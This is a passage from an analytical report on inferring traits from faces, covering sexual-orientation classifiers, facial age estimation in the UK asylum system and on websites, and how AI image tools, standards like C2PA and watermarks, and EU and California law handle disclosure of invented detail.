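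Their warning doesn't depend on the hormone theory. Even if the program relied entirely on grooming and camera angles, it could still expose people, because they make many of those choices unconsciously. Dawei Wang's results support this, because hiding or blurring the face didn't remove the signal. He concludes that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting privacy, because individuals can't do it themselves. Leuner adds that a machine no better than a human judge would still be a new threat, because it can process a whole country's photographs.

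Critics objected that the study lent scientific authority to a guess. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society criticised its white-only sample and its division of people into gay and straight, and quoted GLAAD's Jim Halloran as saying that technology "cannot identify someone's sexual orientation". According to Leuner, Todorov worried that talking about such programs may encourage repressive governments to try them, even if they don't work.

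Kosinski and Wang's description of their results gives this objection some force. In the *Author Note* they call the program "very accurate" and compare its 91% accuracy with 85% for mammograms. But a woman with a suspicious mammogram can have a biopsy, which shows whether she has cancer. No comparable test can confirm a guess about orientation, and asking the person is no safeguard where an honest answer is dangerous. The note also explains the base-rate problem and gives the figure of 47 correct out of 100, but only after the comparison with mammograms.

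Both the warning and the objection matter most where the law punishes gay people. Datta and colleagues count 66 countries that criminalise same-sex activity and six UN member states where it can carry the death penalty. The test would be dangerous there even if most of the people it flagged were straight. In the example with 1,000 people, the police would get 230 names, those of 40 of the 50 gay people and of 190 straight people who could not prove the program wrong.

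## Estimating age from a face

Unlike a guess about sexual orientation, a guess about age can be checked against a passport or birth certificate. Researchers can therefore test an age estimator on millions of photographs of people whose birth dates they know and measure how far off it usually is. But they can't use that figure to tell whether an estimate is right for someone without documents, and the UK Home Office plans to use age estimation on asylum seekers who have none.

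### How a face becomes a number

*Facial age estimation* (2026), the Home Office's public guide to the plan, explains that developers train a program on a very large number of photographs of people whose ages they know. The program converts each photograph into a set of numbers and learns which patterns in the numbers go with which ages. It then converts a new face into numbers in the same way and returns an age, such as 19, without identifying the person.

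The program can only estimate apparent age, meaning how old someone looks. Legal age depends on the date of birth, which the photograph doesn't contain.

Apparent age also changes from day to day. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran age estimators on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The estimates typically changed by one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the program. The six programs in the first round of tests overestimated his age nearly every time, often by about five years. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates changed when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

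Averaging the estimates from several photographs would reduce the daily variation, but it wouldn't help someone like Kalina, whom the programs consistently take for an older man.

### How large the errors are

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average number of years between estimated and true age. If a program guesses 19, 15 and 25 for people aged 17, 18 and 24, it is wrong by 2, 3 and 1 years, so its mean absolute error is 2 years.

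NIST, the US standards agency, runs the best-known public test of software that estimates age from a face (Hanaoka et al.). The test uses about 11 million official photographs, and any developer can submit a program. On one set of visa photographs from Mexico, the lowest mean error of any program fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024 and 2.6 in August 2025. The August 2025 update covers 33 programs, whose mean errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years for people aged 18 to 24 in well-lit photographs from immigration offices.

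The averages hide large differences between groups. NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity and leaves out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the UK and the US. The table shows the mean error, in years, of three companies' latest programs on the immigration-office photographs.

| Group | Regula | Cognitec | Yoti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men born in Eastern Europe | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
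| Women born in Eastern Europe | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Men born in West Africa | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Women born in West Africa | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

All 33 programs made larger errors for Eastern European women than for Eastern European men. The test doesn't show why, because NIST measures the programs' outputs without examining how they work.

Errors tend to grow with age because people's faces age at different rates. The most accurate program was off by about four months for babies under one, but by 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. For women over 50, the mean error on immigration-office photographs ranged from 3.1 to 12.3 years, depending on the program.

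Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that a new program from the company ROC had the lowest error for South Asian women in February 2026, at 2.5 years. This was a slight improvement on the best figure six months earlier, which was 2.6 years.

### Why a check for 18 uses a limit of 25

Suppose a program's age estimates have a mean absolute error of 3 years, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation is then about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, or 3.76 years. The program will estimate that a person who has just turned 16 is 18 or over if it overestimates their age by at least 2 years, or 0.53 standard deviations, which happens about 30% of the time. It will estimate that they are 25 or over if it overestimates by at least 9 years, or 2.39 standard deviations, which happens 0.8% of the time.

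A shop or website that must keep out under-18s can therefore set a limit well above 18 and require anyone who looks younger than that to prove their age in another way. NIST calls this limit the challenge age, and the gap between it and the legal age the buffer. The table applies the same bell curve to other ages and shows how many people would pass without a further check.

| True age | Limit of 18 | Limit of 21 | Limit of 25 |
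|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 17 | 40% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 18 | 50% | 21% | 3% |
| 20 | 70% | 40% | 9% |
| 22 | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

With a limit of 25, the check stops 97% of 18-year-olds and 79% of 22-year-olds, though they are all legally entitled to pass. A somewhat more accurate program would still need a buffer. If the mean error fell to 2.5 years, about what the Home Office gives for the best systems on people aged 16 to 18, a limit of 18 would still let through 26% of 16-year-olds.

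NIST's measurements show the same tradeoff in a real program. Hanaoka and colleagues calculate how many under-18s would get past each limit, on the assumption that 17-year-olds are much more likely to try than 13-year-olds. They also calculate how many adults the check would stop, counting every age from 18 to 71 equally. The program from Cognitec, the company that the Home Office later chose, had these results:

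| Challenge age | Under-18s who pass | Adults whom the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 20.2% |

Raising the limit from 22 to 25 keeps out most of the remaining children. Raising it again to 28 keeps out very few more, but stops about as many additional adults as the previous increase did.

Young adults are stopped much more often than the overall 13.9%. Seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 are below 25, so even a program that never made a mistake would stop 13% of the adults at a limit of 25. Most of the adults stopped are aged 18 to 24, and the rest are older adults whom the program takes for under 25. At that limit, Cognitec's program stopped about 96% of 18-year-olds and seven in eight 20-year-olds.

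The protection from a seven-year buffer also varies with the program, the person's sex and birthplace, and the quality of the photo. At a challenge age of 25, the best program passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds and the worst passed 52%. Cognitec's program passed about 9% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa and none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. It passed 0.5% of boys aged 14 to 17 in immigration-office photographs, but 5.1% in webcam pictures taken at the US border.

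### Access to websites

An adult who is wrongly estimated to be a child can usually show the website an identity document. The site can also require a document from everyone whose estimated age is near the limit, so that most older adults don't have to provide one. People who have no documents, or don't want to give them to a website, may still lose access.

The final report of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025), commissioned by the government before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, broadly supports this approach. It concluded that age checks can be private, efficient and effective, but that no single method suits every use. It treated some errors near an age limit as inevitable, so services that use facial estimates need a fallback method. Providing one is harder at a limit of 16 than at 18, because fewer people near the limit have a driving licence or another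 document of their own.

NIST's figures may also not apply to websites. NIST gives the program one stored photograph, whereas a website may let users try again. Since estimates vary with expression and glasses, a 17-year-old who can retry will sometimes pass on a later attempt. The test also excludes make-up, disguises and other attempts to cheat.

### Guessing age from behaviour

ChatGPT's age estimation starts with account data and behavior rather than a face. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), OpenAI says its model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, how they use the service over time and their stated age. If the model estimates that the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, for example on graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play.

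When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, or has too little information, it also applies the under-18 settings. This default may restrict some adults, but it avoids giving adult settings to a child whose age is uncertain. An adult can correct the mistake by confirming their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an identity-checking company.

These signals are even less direct evidence of age than a face. Adults and teenagers can keep the same hours and ask for help with the same schoolwork, and a teacher's account might resemble a pupil's. NIST's error figures come from photographs alone, so they don't apply to these signals. The selfie also replaces one estimate with another, so an adult who looks young could fail both checks, leaving the document as the only dependable correction.

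### Asylum seekers without documents

The UK already judges age by appearance at its border. If an asylum seeker claims to be a child but has no documents and looks older, immigration officers make an initial decision about their age. According to the Home Office guide, officers may treat the person as an adult without further assessment only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" they are significantly over 18. Otherwise, officers refer the person to a local authority as a child, and social workers often carry out a longer assessment.

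The officers assessed 1,885 people as adults between July and December 2025, and 17% of them, about 320, later turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, since not everyone went on to a full assessment.

If officers mistake a child for an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and can face detention and forced removal, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*. The opposite error can place an adult in a school or children's home. Both errors put children at risk, so a buffer can't simply shift the errors to people who would only be inconvenienced.

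In July 2025 the government announced that it would test facial age estimation. It had hoped to bring the technology into the asylum system by 2026, according to EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*. In May 2026 it signed a contract with Cognitec, a Dresden company. According to the Home Office guide published that month, the technology is not yet in use, testing will continue throughout 2026, and use at the border should begin in 2027. An officer will still make each decision, with the estimate as additional information.

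The case for the plan is that an estimate could make officers reconsider a wrong judgement. They work under pressure, and an estimate of 16 for someone they had taken for 25 might prevent a serious mistake. The Home Office also notes that the method is quick and needs no X-ray or scan. The test of the plan is therefore whether officers who see an estimate make better decisions than officers who don't, which a program's average error doesn't measure.

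### What the tests found

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025 on its tests of seven age-estimation programs. The tests used 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. On average, the best program estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18. Its mean error for males from sub-Saharan Africa was twice that for other groups, and its mean error for girls from the region was 4.6 years. In 2025, officers questioned the ages of more people from sub-Saharan Africa than from any other group. Lighthouse Reports couldn't establish whether the best program was Cognitec's.

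Only about 500 people in the test had photographs from their first meeting with officials, which is when age disputes usually arise. Those photographs were routinely worse than pictures of the same people taken months later. The Home Office's researchers also suspected that stress and hard journeys had made some people look older, but they couldn't separate this effect from that of the poor photographs. If they were right, the errors would be largest at the first meeting, when officers plan to use the estimate.

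Lighthouse Reports then analysed NIST's results for the program that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. With a limit of 18, the program classed more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in the border pictures, and more than a third in the immigration-office pictures. The bell curve above gave 30%. Errors centred on zero would put fewer than half of 16-year-olds above 18, so the program must have been systematically overestimating their ages in the border pictures.

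The training data is one possible explanation. If a face could belong to a 16-year-old or a 22-year-old, and the training set contains far more 22-year-olds, a program that minimises its average error will give an age closer to 22. Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that the reasons for bias are extremely complex and often related to image quality. The company said that other programs are also biased and that it is working to reduce the problem.

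Officers would not necessarily treat two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults, because the Home Office guide says the technology can allow a margin like the one officers already apply. The guide doesn't say how large the margin would be. A higher limit would protect many more children, but it would increase the relative differences between groups. Lighthouse Reports found that a 16-year-old born in West Africa was more than twice as likely to be classed as an adult as one born in Eastern Europe when the limit was 18, and more than ten times as likely when it was 24.

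Suppose a program's age estimates follow a bell curve, and are two years too high on average for one group but correct on average for another. With a limit of 18, it passes 50% of 16-year-olds in the first group and 30% in the second. Raising the limit to 25 cuts those rates to 3.1% and 0.8%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 2, but 16-year-olds in the first group become nearly four times as likely to pass as those in the second, up from 1.7 times.

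### The objections

In June 2026, 63 organisations asked the Home Office to halt the plan, in an open letter published in Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026). They argued that violence, malnutrition, lack of sleep and exposure to salt water can make asylum-seeking children look older, so a program trained on other children will misjudge their ages. Training it on asylum-seeking children might help, but the organisations saw no lawful way to get valid consent. They also asked for the unpublished test results that the Home Office had called promising, and for an explanation of how people could contest an estimate.

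The Home Office's main answer to critics is that the officer decides. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that this offers little reassurance because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. The British Association of Social Workers expects "major safeguarding mistakes", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology*.

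An officer and the program may also make the same mistake. If exhaustion makes a 16-year-old look 22, both are likely to overestimate the age, and the officer may take the program's answer as independent support for their own estimate. The program's estimate helps most when its errors differ from the officer's, but nothing published so far shows how often they do.

The Home Office disbanded its scientific committee on age assessment days before the plan was announced. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who had served on it, told Lighthouse Reports he suspected this was because the members "would have been quite damning about it". The Home Office says it has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its testing and trial reports independently.

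### What an honest estimate would include

The Home Office guide gives "This person is estimated to be 19 years old" as an example of what a program may return. If the mean error is 3 years and errors follow the bell curve used above, 95% of estimates fall within about 7.4 years of the true age. The result would therefore be better reported as "probably between 12 and 26", even before accounting for how common each age is among the people checked. An officer who saw that range would be less likely to treat 19 as proof of adulthood.

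The range should also fit the person and the photograph. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, the mean error is 4.6 years, which widens the range to about 11 years either way. If a program usually overestimates a group's ages, the range should also shift downwards, because a wide range around the wrong centre would still mislead.

Near the limit, the program shouldn't give a yes or no. A website can let people through when the whole estimated age range is above 18 and ask everybody else for a document. Border officers could send a disputed case to social workers when the estimate is low, but would never use a high estimate as a reason to treat someone as an adult. This rule would still catch some of the officers' mistakes and reduce the harm from automation bias, but more adults would spend time in children's services while they wait for a full assessment.

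An appeal needs evidence other than a second estimate from the same program, which would probably repeat any systematic error. ChatGPT users can supply a document. An asylum seeker without one needs to see the estimate and its range, and to have someone who didn't make the first decision consider other evidence, such as school records or a social worker's assessment. The Home Office guide mentions fuller assessments for people officers treat as children, but describes no way for people they treat as adults to challenge the estimate.

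## How models and products can say that an output is invented

An age estimator can print a range next to its answer, but a sharpened face is a single picture with no obvious place to show doubt. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a face 16 pixels wide and asks an AI assistant to show who it is. Many different faces produce the same pixels when shrunk to that size, so the assistant can't recover the right one. It can still choose how to respond, but each option has a drawback.

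| Response | What the user learns | What remains after a screenshot or repost | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and explain | The pixels fit many people | No picture exists to repost | Restoring family photographs |
| Return one sharp face silently | Nothing about the guessing | The face | None |
| Add a written caveat | The details are guesses | The face, usually without the caveat | None |
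| Put a label in the picture | The details are guesses | The face and the label, unless someone crops or edits it | A clean print |
| Return several different faces | Which features the input leaves open | All the faces, or only the one somebody picks | Little, but the user must choose |

### Five answers to one request

Users lose the most from a refusal when they already know who is in the picture. Someone with a tiny scan of their grandmother as a girl may want a portrait for the wall, and a few invented eyelashes would do little harm. An assistant could agree to sharpen photos of relatives and refuse photos of strangers, but the wording of a request is a weak safeguard because a user who wants a stranger's name can claim that the stranger is their grandmother.

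An assistant that refuses a request can still help. It can ask for the original file, which may be larger than the copy, or for more frames if the picture came from a video. If the user has clear photographs of a relative, the assistant can use them to repair a damaged photograph of the same person.

If the assistant responds to "who is this?" with an invented face and no caveat, the user has every reason to believe that the face is real. A written caveat corrects this for a user who reads it. A specific one, such as "Your picture has 256 pixels, so I made up the eyes, nose and mouth", works better than a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, because it is more informative. But when someone shares the picture outside the chat, the caveat doesn't go with it. The caption on one of the unmasked pictures from Minneapolis, PULSE's notice on its code page and the Utah sheriff's later disclaimer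 had the same weakness.

A visible label inside the picture survives a screenshot, but it is easy to crop out if it sits in a corner. A label across the face is harder to remove, but it ruins a family portrait, and another AI tool can still paint over it by inventing what was underneath. A product could spare family portraits by giving them only hidden marks and putting visible labels on reconstructions of strangers, but it would again have to rely on what the user says about the picture.

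Returning several faces answers the question in a different way, because the user can see that the input doesn't determine one person. However, a few random samples can agree by chance. Suppose that, given the input, the person wore no glasses with probability 0.8 and wore glasses with probability 0.2. Four independent samples will all agree with probability

0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.41

So about 41% of the time, the four faces won't show that glasses were uncertain. With eight faces, this still happens about 17% of the time. A program can avoid the problem by generating many faces and showing the ones that differ most, but then the user sees the range of possibilities and not how likely each one is. If the model's prior is too narrow, even a large set will leave out faces that fit.

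For the request as the user made it, the assistant would probably do best to decline to name or portray the person as if it knew who they were, and to offer several different faces in one labeled image, next to the original 16 pixels. Someone could still crop the image to one face and post it, but they would have to remove the evidence that the faces are guesses.

### Signals inside the file

Products can also attach a record to the picture. The main standard comes from C2PA (the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its records, known as Content Credentials, work like this:

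1. A camera or editing program writes statements about the file, such as which tool made it and what edits the tool applied.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the image data changes, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company or device.
4. Anyone with a suitable viewer can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has altered the image without updating the record, the two no longer match.

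An edited picture's record can also refer to the source file. For the 16-pixel face, this could let a later viewer see how little detail the assistant had. The signature shows who made the statements in the record and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the face is accurate. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites strip such data from uploads, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is genuine.

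One of the statements can be the picture's source type, chosen from a list maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for news organisations. The list has separate categories for an ordinary digital capture, a picture combined from several frames, minor correction by an algorithm, editing with generative AI and creation with generative AI. These categories separate conventional sharpening from invented detail, as long as the software chooses the right one. But they don't measure how much a tool invented, so a photograph with one litter bin painted out and a portrait built from 256 pixels both count as edited with generative AI.

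An invisible watermark puts the signal in the pixels instead of next to them. In a simple version, a program makes a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and adds it to the picture. Nobody notices a change of one grey level out of 255. To look for the mark, a detector takes each pixel's difference from its surroundings, multiplies it by the pattern's value at that point and adds up the results.

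The positive and negative products nearly cancel in an unmarked picture, but in a marked one each pixel adds about 1 to the total, giving about 1,048,576 for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If the differences normally have a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, the total has a chance standard deviation of only 20 × 1,024 = 20,480, so the marked picture's total is about 51 times that. Even a crop of 100 by 100 pixels gives a total of 10,000 against a chance standard deviation of 2,000, if the detector can line up the pattern.

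Shrinking the picture would destroy this simple mark, because it averages neighbouring +1s and −1s. Practical systems such as Google's SynthID use neural networks trained to make marks that survive common changes, including resizing and compression. A watermark can therefore survive a screenshot that removes the Content Credentials. But people who see the screenshot learn about the watermark only if they or a platform runs the detector, and a positive result usually shows only that a certain company's tool was involved.

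A developer also can't enforce a watermark on a model that people run on their own computers. The Build's *SB 1000*, a blog post on California's law, points out that someone with the model's weights can remove the watermarking step in an afternoon.

### A phone picture that is partly generated

Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in 2025, uses a generative model to sharpen photographs at its highest zoom levels, up to 100x. Its longest lens magnifies 5x and has a 48-megapixel sensor. At 100x, the phone uses only a twentieth of the sensor's width and height, which leaves 48 million / 400 = 120,000 pixels. If the finished picture has 12 million pixels, it has 100 for each sensor pixel used.

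The result is partly a real photograph, because the sensor recorded light from an actual building and the main shapes probably match it. But the lettering on a distant sign may be as invented as the Squier logo in Auckland. These letters seem even more trustworthy than those in a picture run through a separate AI tool, because the photographer was there.

Google attaches Content Credentials to photographs from the phone's camera app and uses them to record any use of AI tools. At launch, Google said that the generative zoom would not alter people in the frame, which leaves the 16-pixel face blurred. This protects strangers with little loss, because the rest of the scene still gets sharper. But it also makes the picture harder to interpret, since a viewer who sees a blurred person in front of a sharp sign may reasonably think the camera focused on the sign.

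A phone can save the unenhanced picture along with the enhanced one. Unlike a label, the unenhanced picture lets the owner check whether the blur contained any trace of the letters that appear in the enhanced one.

### Uncertainty maps

Some tools could overlay an uncertainty map on the picture, colouring each area by how much the reconstruction might differ from the true content. They could estimate this, for example, by running the reconstruction several times and measuring how much each area varies.

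Conformal prediction, the technique behind the threshold for trusted areas that Adame and colleagues used, gives such maps a statistical guarantee. As Cohen and colleagues explain, it uses a set of examples with known answers to turn a single estimate into a range, and it doesn't require retraining the model. For the uploaded face, it could work like this:

1. The developer takes 99 sharp faces, shrinks them to 16 pixels and lets the program reconstruct them.
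2. At a chosen point, such as the corner of the mouth, the developer measures how far each reconstruction is from its original and sorts the 99 errors.
3. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 60 grey levels. If the program gives the new face a value of 128 at that point, the range is 68 to 188.

If the new face comes from the same kind of source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99 errors.

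A conformal mask shows such results on the image by highlighting or covering the areas with high uncertainty. On the 16-pixel face, it would have to cover nearly all the fine detail. The result would look much like the blurred upload, so the mask would keep the user from mistaking invented detail for real detail, but it would also remove most of what they asked for.

Like the limit in Adame and colleagues' method, the 90% is an average. The ranges could be right only 50% of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of the faces, and 94.4% of the time for everyone else, and still be right 90% of the time overall. The guarantee also covers each pixel separately, so in a portrait of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 105,000 could lie outside their ranges on average, and they might all be around the eyes.

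Cohen and colleagues mention a newer method that accounts for how pixels vary together, so its range contains the whole true image with a probability the user chooses. This guarantee is stronger, but a range wide enough to contain the right face will also contain many wrong ones. Either kind of map is also usually a separate image, so a person can repost the face without it.

### What developers ask of their models

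The May 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A single crisp face with no caveat would almost certainly be a confident wrong answer to "who is this?", the worst outcome on the list. Refusing ranks above giving a wrong face with a caveat. The ranking fits the grandmother's portrait less well, because her family wants a plausible picture rather than an answer.

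Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for calibrated uncertainty and forbids creating false impressions, including through actions or misleading implications. This seems to rule out presenting an invented face as a recovered one. But the honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to role play or other performances that both sides understand as such. A reconstruction could be either, depending on whether the user wants evidence or an illustration.

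Google and xAI also have rules for users. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids deceiving others by claiming that a person alone made AI-generated content. It wouldn't cover someone who shares a sharpened face believing it is accurate. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy forbids violating people's privacy and making pornographic likenesses of them. These rules put much of the responsibility on the user, who may know less than the developer about how the picture was made.

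OpenAI has tested a related problem in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 with vision used the term "ungrounded inference" for conclusions that the text or image doesn't justify. The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 applied the idea to voices and divided it in two:

- Ungrounded inference is a guess about something the audio can't determine, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion or sexual preference. OpenAI trained the model to refuse.
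- Sensitive trait attribution is a guess about something the audio could plausibly reveal, such as an accent. OpenAI trained the model to answer with a hedge, for example that the speaker sounds British.

The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. In April 2025, the system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models again reported image tests, which checked whether the models refused to identify people and avoided ungrounded inferences when pressed to make them.

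The division in the GPT-4o card is also useful for the 16-pixel face. The picture may support a hedged statement that the person has dark hair, but not one about the shape of the nose. However, these tests concern what a model states about a person, so a model could pass them by declining to name the stranger and still draw a detailed face when the user asks for a sharper picture.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether assistants warn users when they unblur or unmask a face. Cooper and Farid measured how closely unmasked faces resembled the real ones, but not whether the tools gave warnings. Researchers could test this fairly easily by sending the same small faces to several assistants with different requests, from "who is this?" to "restore my grandmother", and recording whether each one refused, added a caveat or marked the file. They would also need to check whether the caveat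 named the invented features, since a general remark about AI quality would not help users much.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that provides an AI tool and the person or organisation that uses it. The provider must put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated or manipulated images and offer a way to detect it. Anyone who uses the tool professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that visibly and can't rely on the provider's hidden mark to do so.

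The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article. A deepfake must resemble an existing person, object, place or event and falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and it doesn't require the maker to intend deception. An invented face presented as a real stranger could therefore qualify even if it resembles no actual person.

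But private individuals acting for personal, non-professional purposes don't have to add the visible label. If the user with the 16-pixel face posts the result on a personal account, Article 50 probably doesn't require them to label it. A platform that only passes on the picture doesn't have to label it either, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve the hidden mark.

Police may omit the label if a law authorises that use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, so police publicity isn't automatically exempt. A European force that posted a sharpened picture of a stolen guitar would still have to consider whether the picture was a deepfake and whether such a law applied.

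Under a separate rule, an organisation that uses software to sort people by age or gender from their faces must tell them that the system is operating, except in some police work. The Commission's example is a notice at the entrance to an exhibition room. The notice doesn't have to mention error rates. The duty to mark outputs generally doesn't cover a short result such as "19", because the guidelines exclude short sequences of numbers and letters.

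Companies can show that they comply with Article 50 by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which has one part for providers, one for professional users, and an optional EU icon. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that break Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

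### California drops the visible label

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The original rules, described in Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), required providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and supply a free detection tool.

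Less than two months later, on 30 September, a new California law, SB 1000, took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It removed the visible option and extended the hidden disclosure to providers of any size. The disclosure must include the provider, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content.

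According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels create a binary signal. He was concerned that people would assume unlabelled content was authentic and labelled content was suspect, whether or not that was justified. The argument has some force for sharpened pictures, because many of them carry no label. But a hidden disclosure doesn't help someone looking at the sharp face that replaced the 16-pixel one until software reads the disclosure and displays the result.

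California plans to make large platforms do that from January 2027, although the legislature was considering changes to the platform rules in August 2026. The main dates in both places are:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: visible labels for deepfakes, and hidden marks from new systems. California: hidden disclosures from large providers |
| 30 September 2026 | California: hidden disclosures from providers of any size, with no required option of a visible label |
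| 2 December 2026 | EU: hidden marks from systems launched before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must detect and display embedded source data |
| 2 February 2027 | EU: deadline for providers to make watermark detection work across systems |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of cameras and phones must let users embed source data |

California's attorney general and other government lawyers can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The Act doesn't apply to text, so it wouldn't require a disclosure from an assistant that only described the person in the 16-pixel face in writing.

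### Sharpening as an exempt edit

Both laws exempt minor edits, including sharpening. In the version of SB 1000 that CalMatters (2026) publishes, a "minor modification" means any of eight kinds of change, including sharpening, scaling and cropping. The list doesn't limit how much detail sharpening may add. In everyday language, turning a 16-pixel face into a portrait is scaling plus sharpening, so a provider could argue that the portrait needs no disclosure. A court might answer that inventing facial features isn't minor, but it would be relying more on the word "minor" than on the list.

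The European exemption depends more on the result. To qualify, standard editing must not generate new content, and other alterations must not substantially change the input or its meaning. The guidelines exempt "sharpening for enhanced clarity" and "pixel filling" for the same purpose, but require a mark for "substantial facial modification". The 16-pixel face could fit all three descriptions. Requiring a mark seems the better reading, because nearly all the facial detail in the portrait is new. A milder case, such as a phone sharpening a distant sign, is harder to decide.

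The test is also difficult to apply to the harm that matters most here. Whether the Auckland tool changed the meaning of the photograph depends on what the blurred headstock showed, and neither the software nor its provider has that information. If the tool had happened to write "Fender", the same process would have produced a true picture. A workable rule would require a mark whenever the software generates readable letters or facial features that the input didn't contain, whether or not they are correct.

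According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines would have required marks on colourised black-and-white pictures. The final version exempts colourising. This spares people who restore family albums some trouble, but the colour of a uniform or a flag can matter to a historian, and the grey in the original could often have come from several colours.

### Which parts did the AI invent?

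Even a correct label usually applies to the whole file. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) describes three icons: a basic version, one for "Fully AI-Generated" content and one for "Partially AI-Modified" content. The portrait made from 16 pixels started as a real photograph, so the "Partially AI-Modified" icon would be the natural choice. A viewer could easily take "partially" to mean that someone had retouched the background, when the AI had invented most of the face.

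An early draft of the code would have required professional users to distinguish AI-assisted from fully AI-generated content. The final code dropped this requirement, according to the law firm Freshfields, although users can still choose between the icons. California requires a hidden disclosure of whether a system created or altered the content, but not of where it made changes. The EU doesn't require providers to keep a full history of edits.

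C2PA's format lets a program record which regions of a picture it changed, and Freshfields notes that the EU's basic icon can lead to a second, interactive layer. A tool that removes a mask could use these to outline the mouth it drew. An outline would be less useful for a sharpened face, because invented detail covers the whole face and lies on top of colours that the camera recorded. A plain sentence would be clearer, such as "AI drew this face from an image 16 pixels wide. Other faces fit equally well." If the tool also showed the original image beside the sharpened one, a viewer could see how little information the sharpened face was based on.

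## What disclosure changes in the people who see it

A label such as "AI drew this face from an image 16 pixels wide" can affect viewers only if they notice and believe it. They then have to apply it when they judge what the picture seems to show, and act on that judgement when they decide whether to share the picture, accuse somebody or find a defendant guilty. A label can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next, and most studies measure only some of them.

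### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments for *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

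The video in the first two experiments shows a fictional local politician, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he took a bribe, apparently while being filmed in secret. A control group watched a version with sound effects covering the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

Clark and Lewandowsky report in *Seeing is Believing*, the supplement to their preprint, that people in the first experiment who had read the warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. Yet the same people had mostly accepted the warning. They averaged 1.27 on a similar scale for whether the video was fake, compared with −0.07 in the control group.

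The second experiment added a group with no warning and a group with a generic warning, which didn't single out the video they watched. It also had some people watch an ordinary video instead of a deepfake.

| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty | The video is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | −0.29 | 0.00 |
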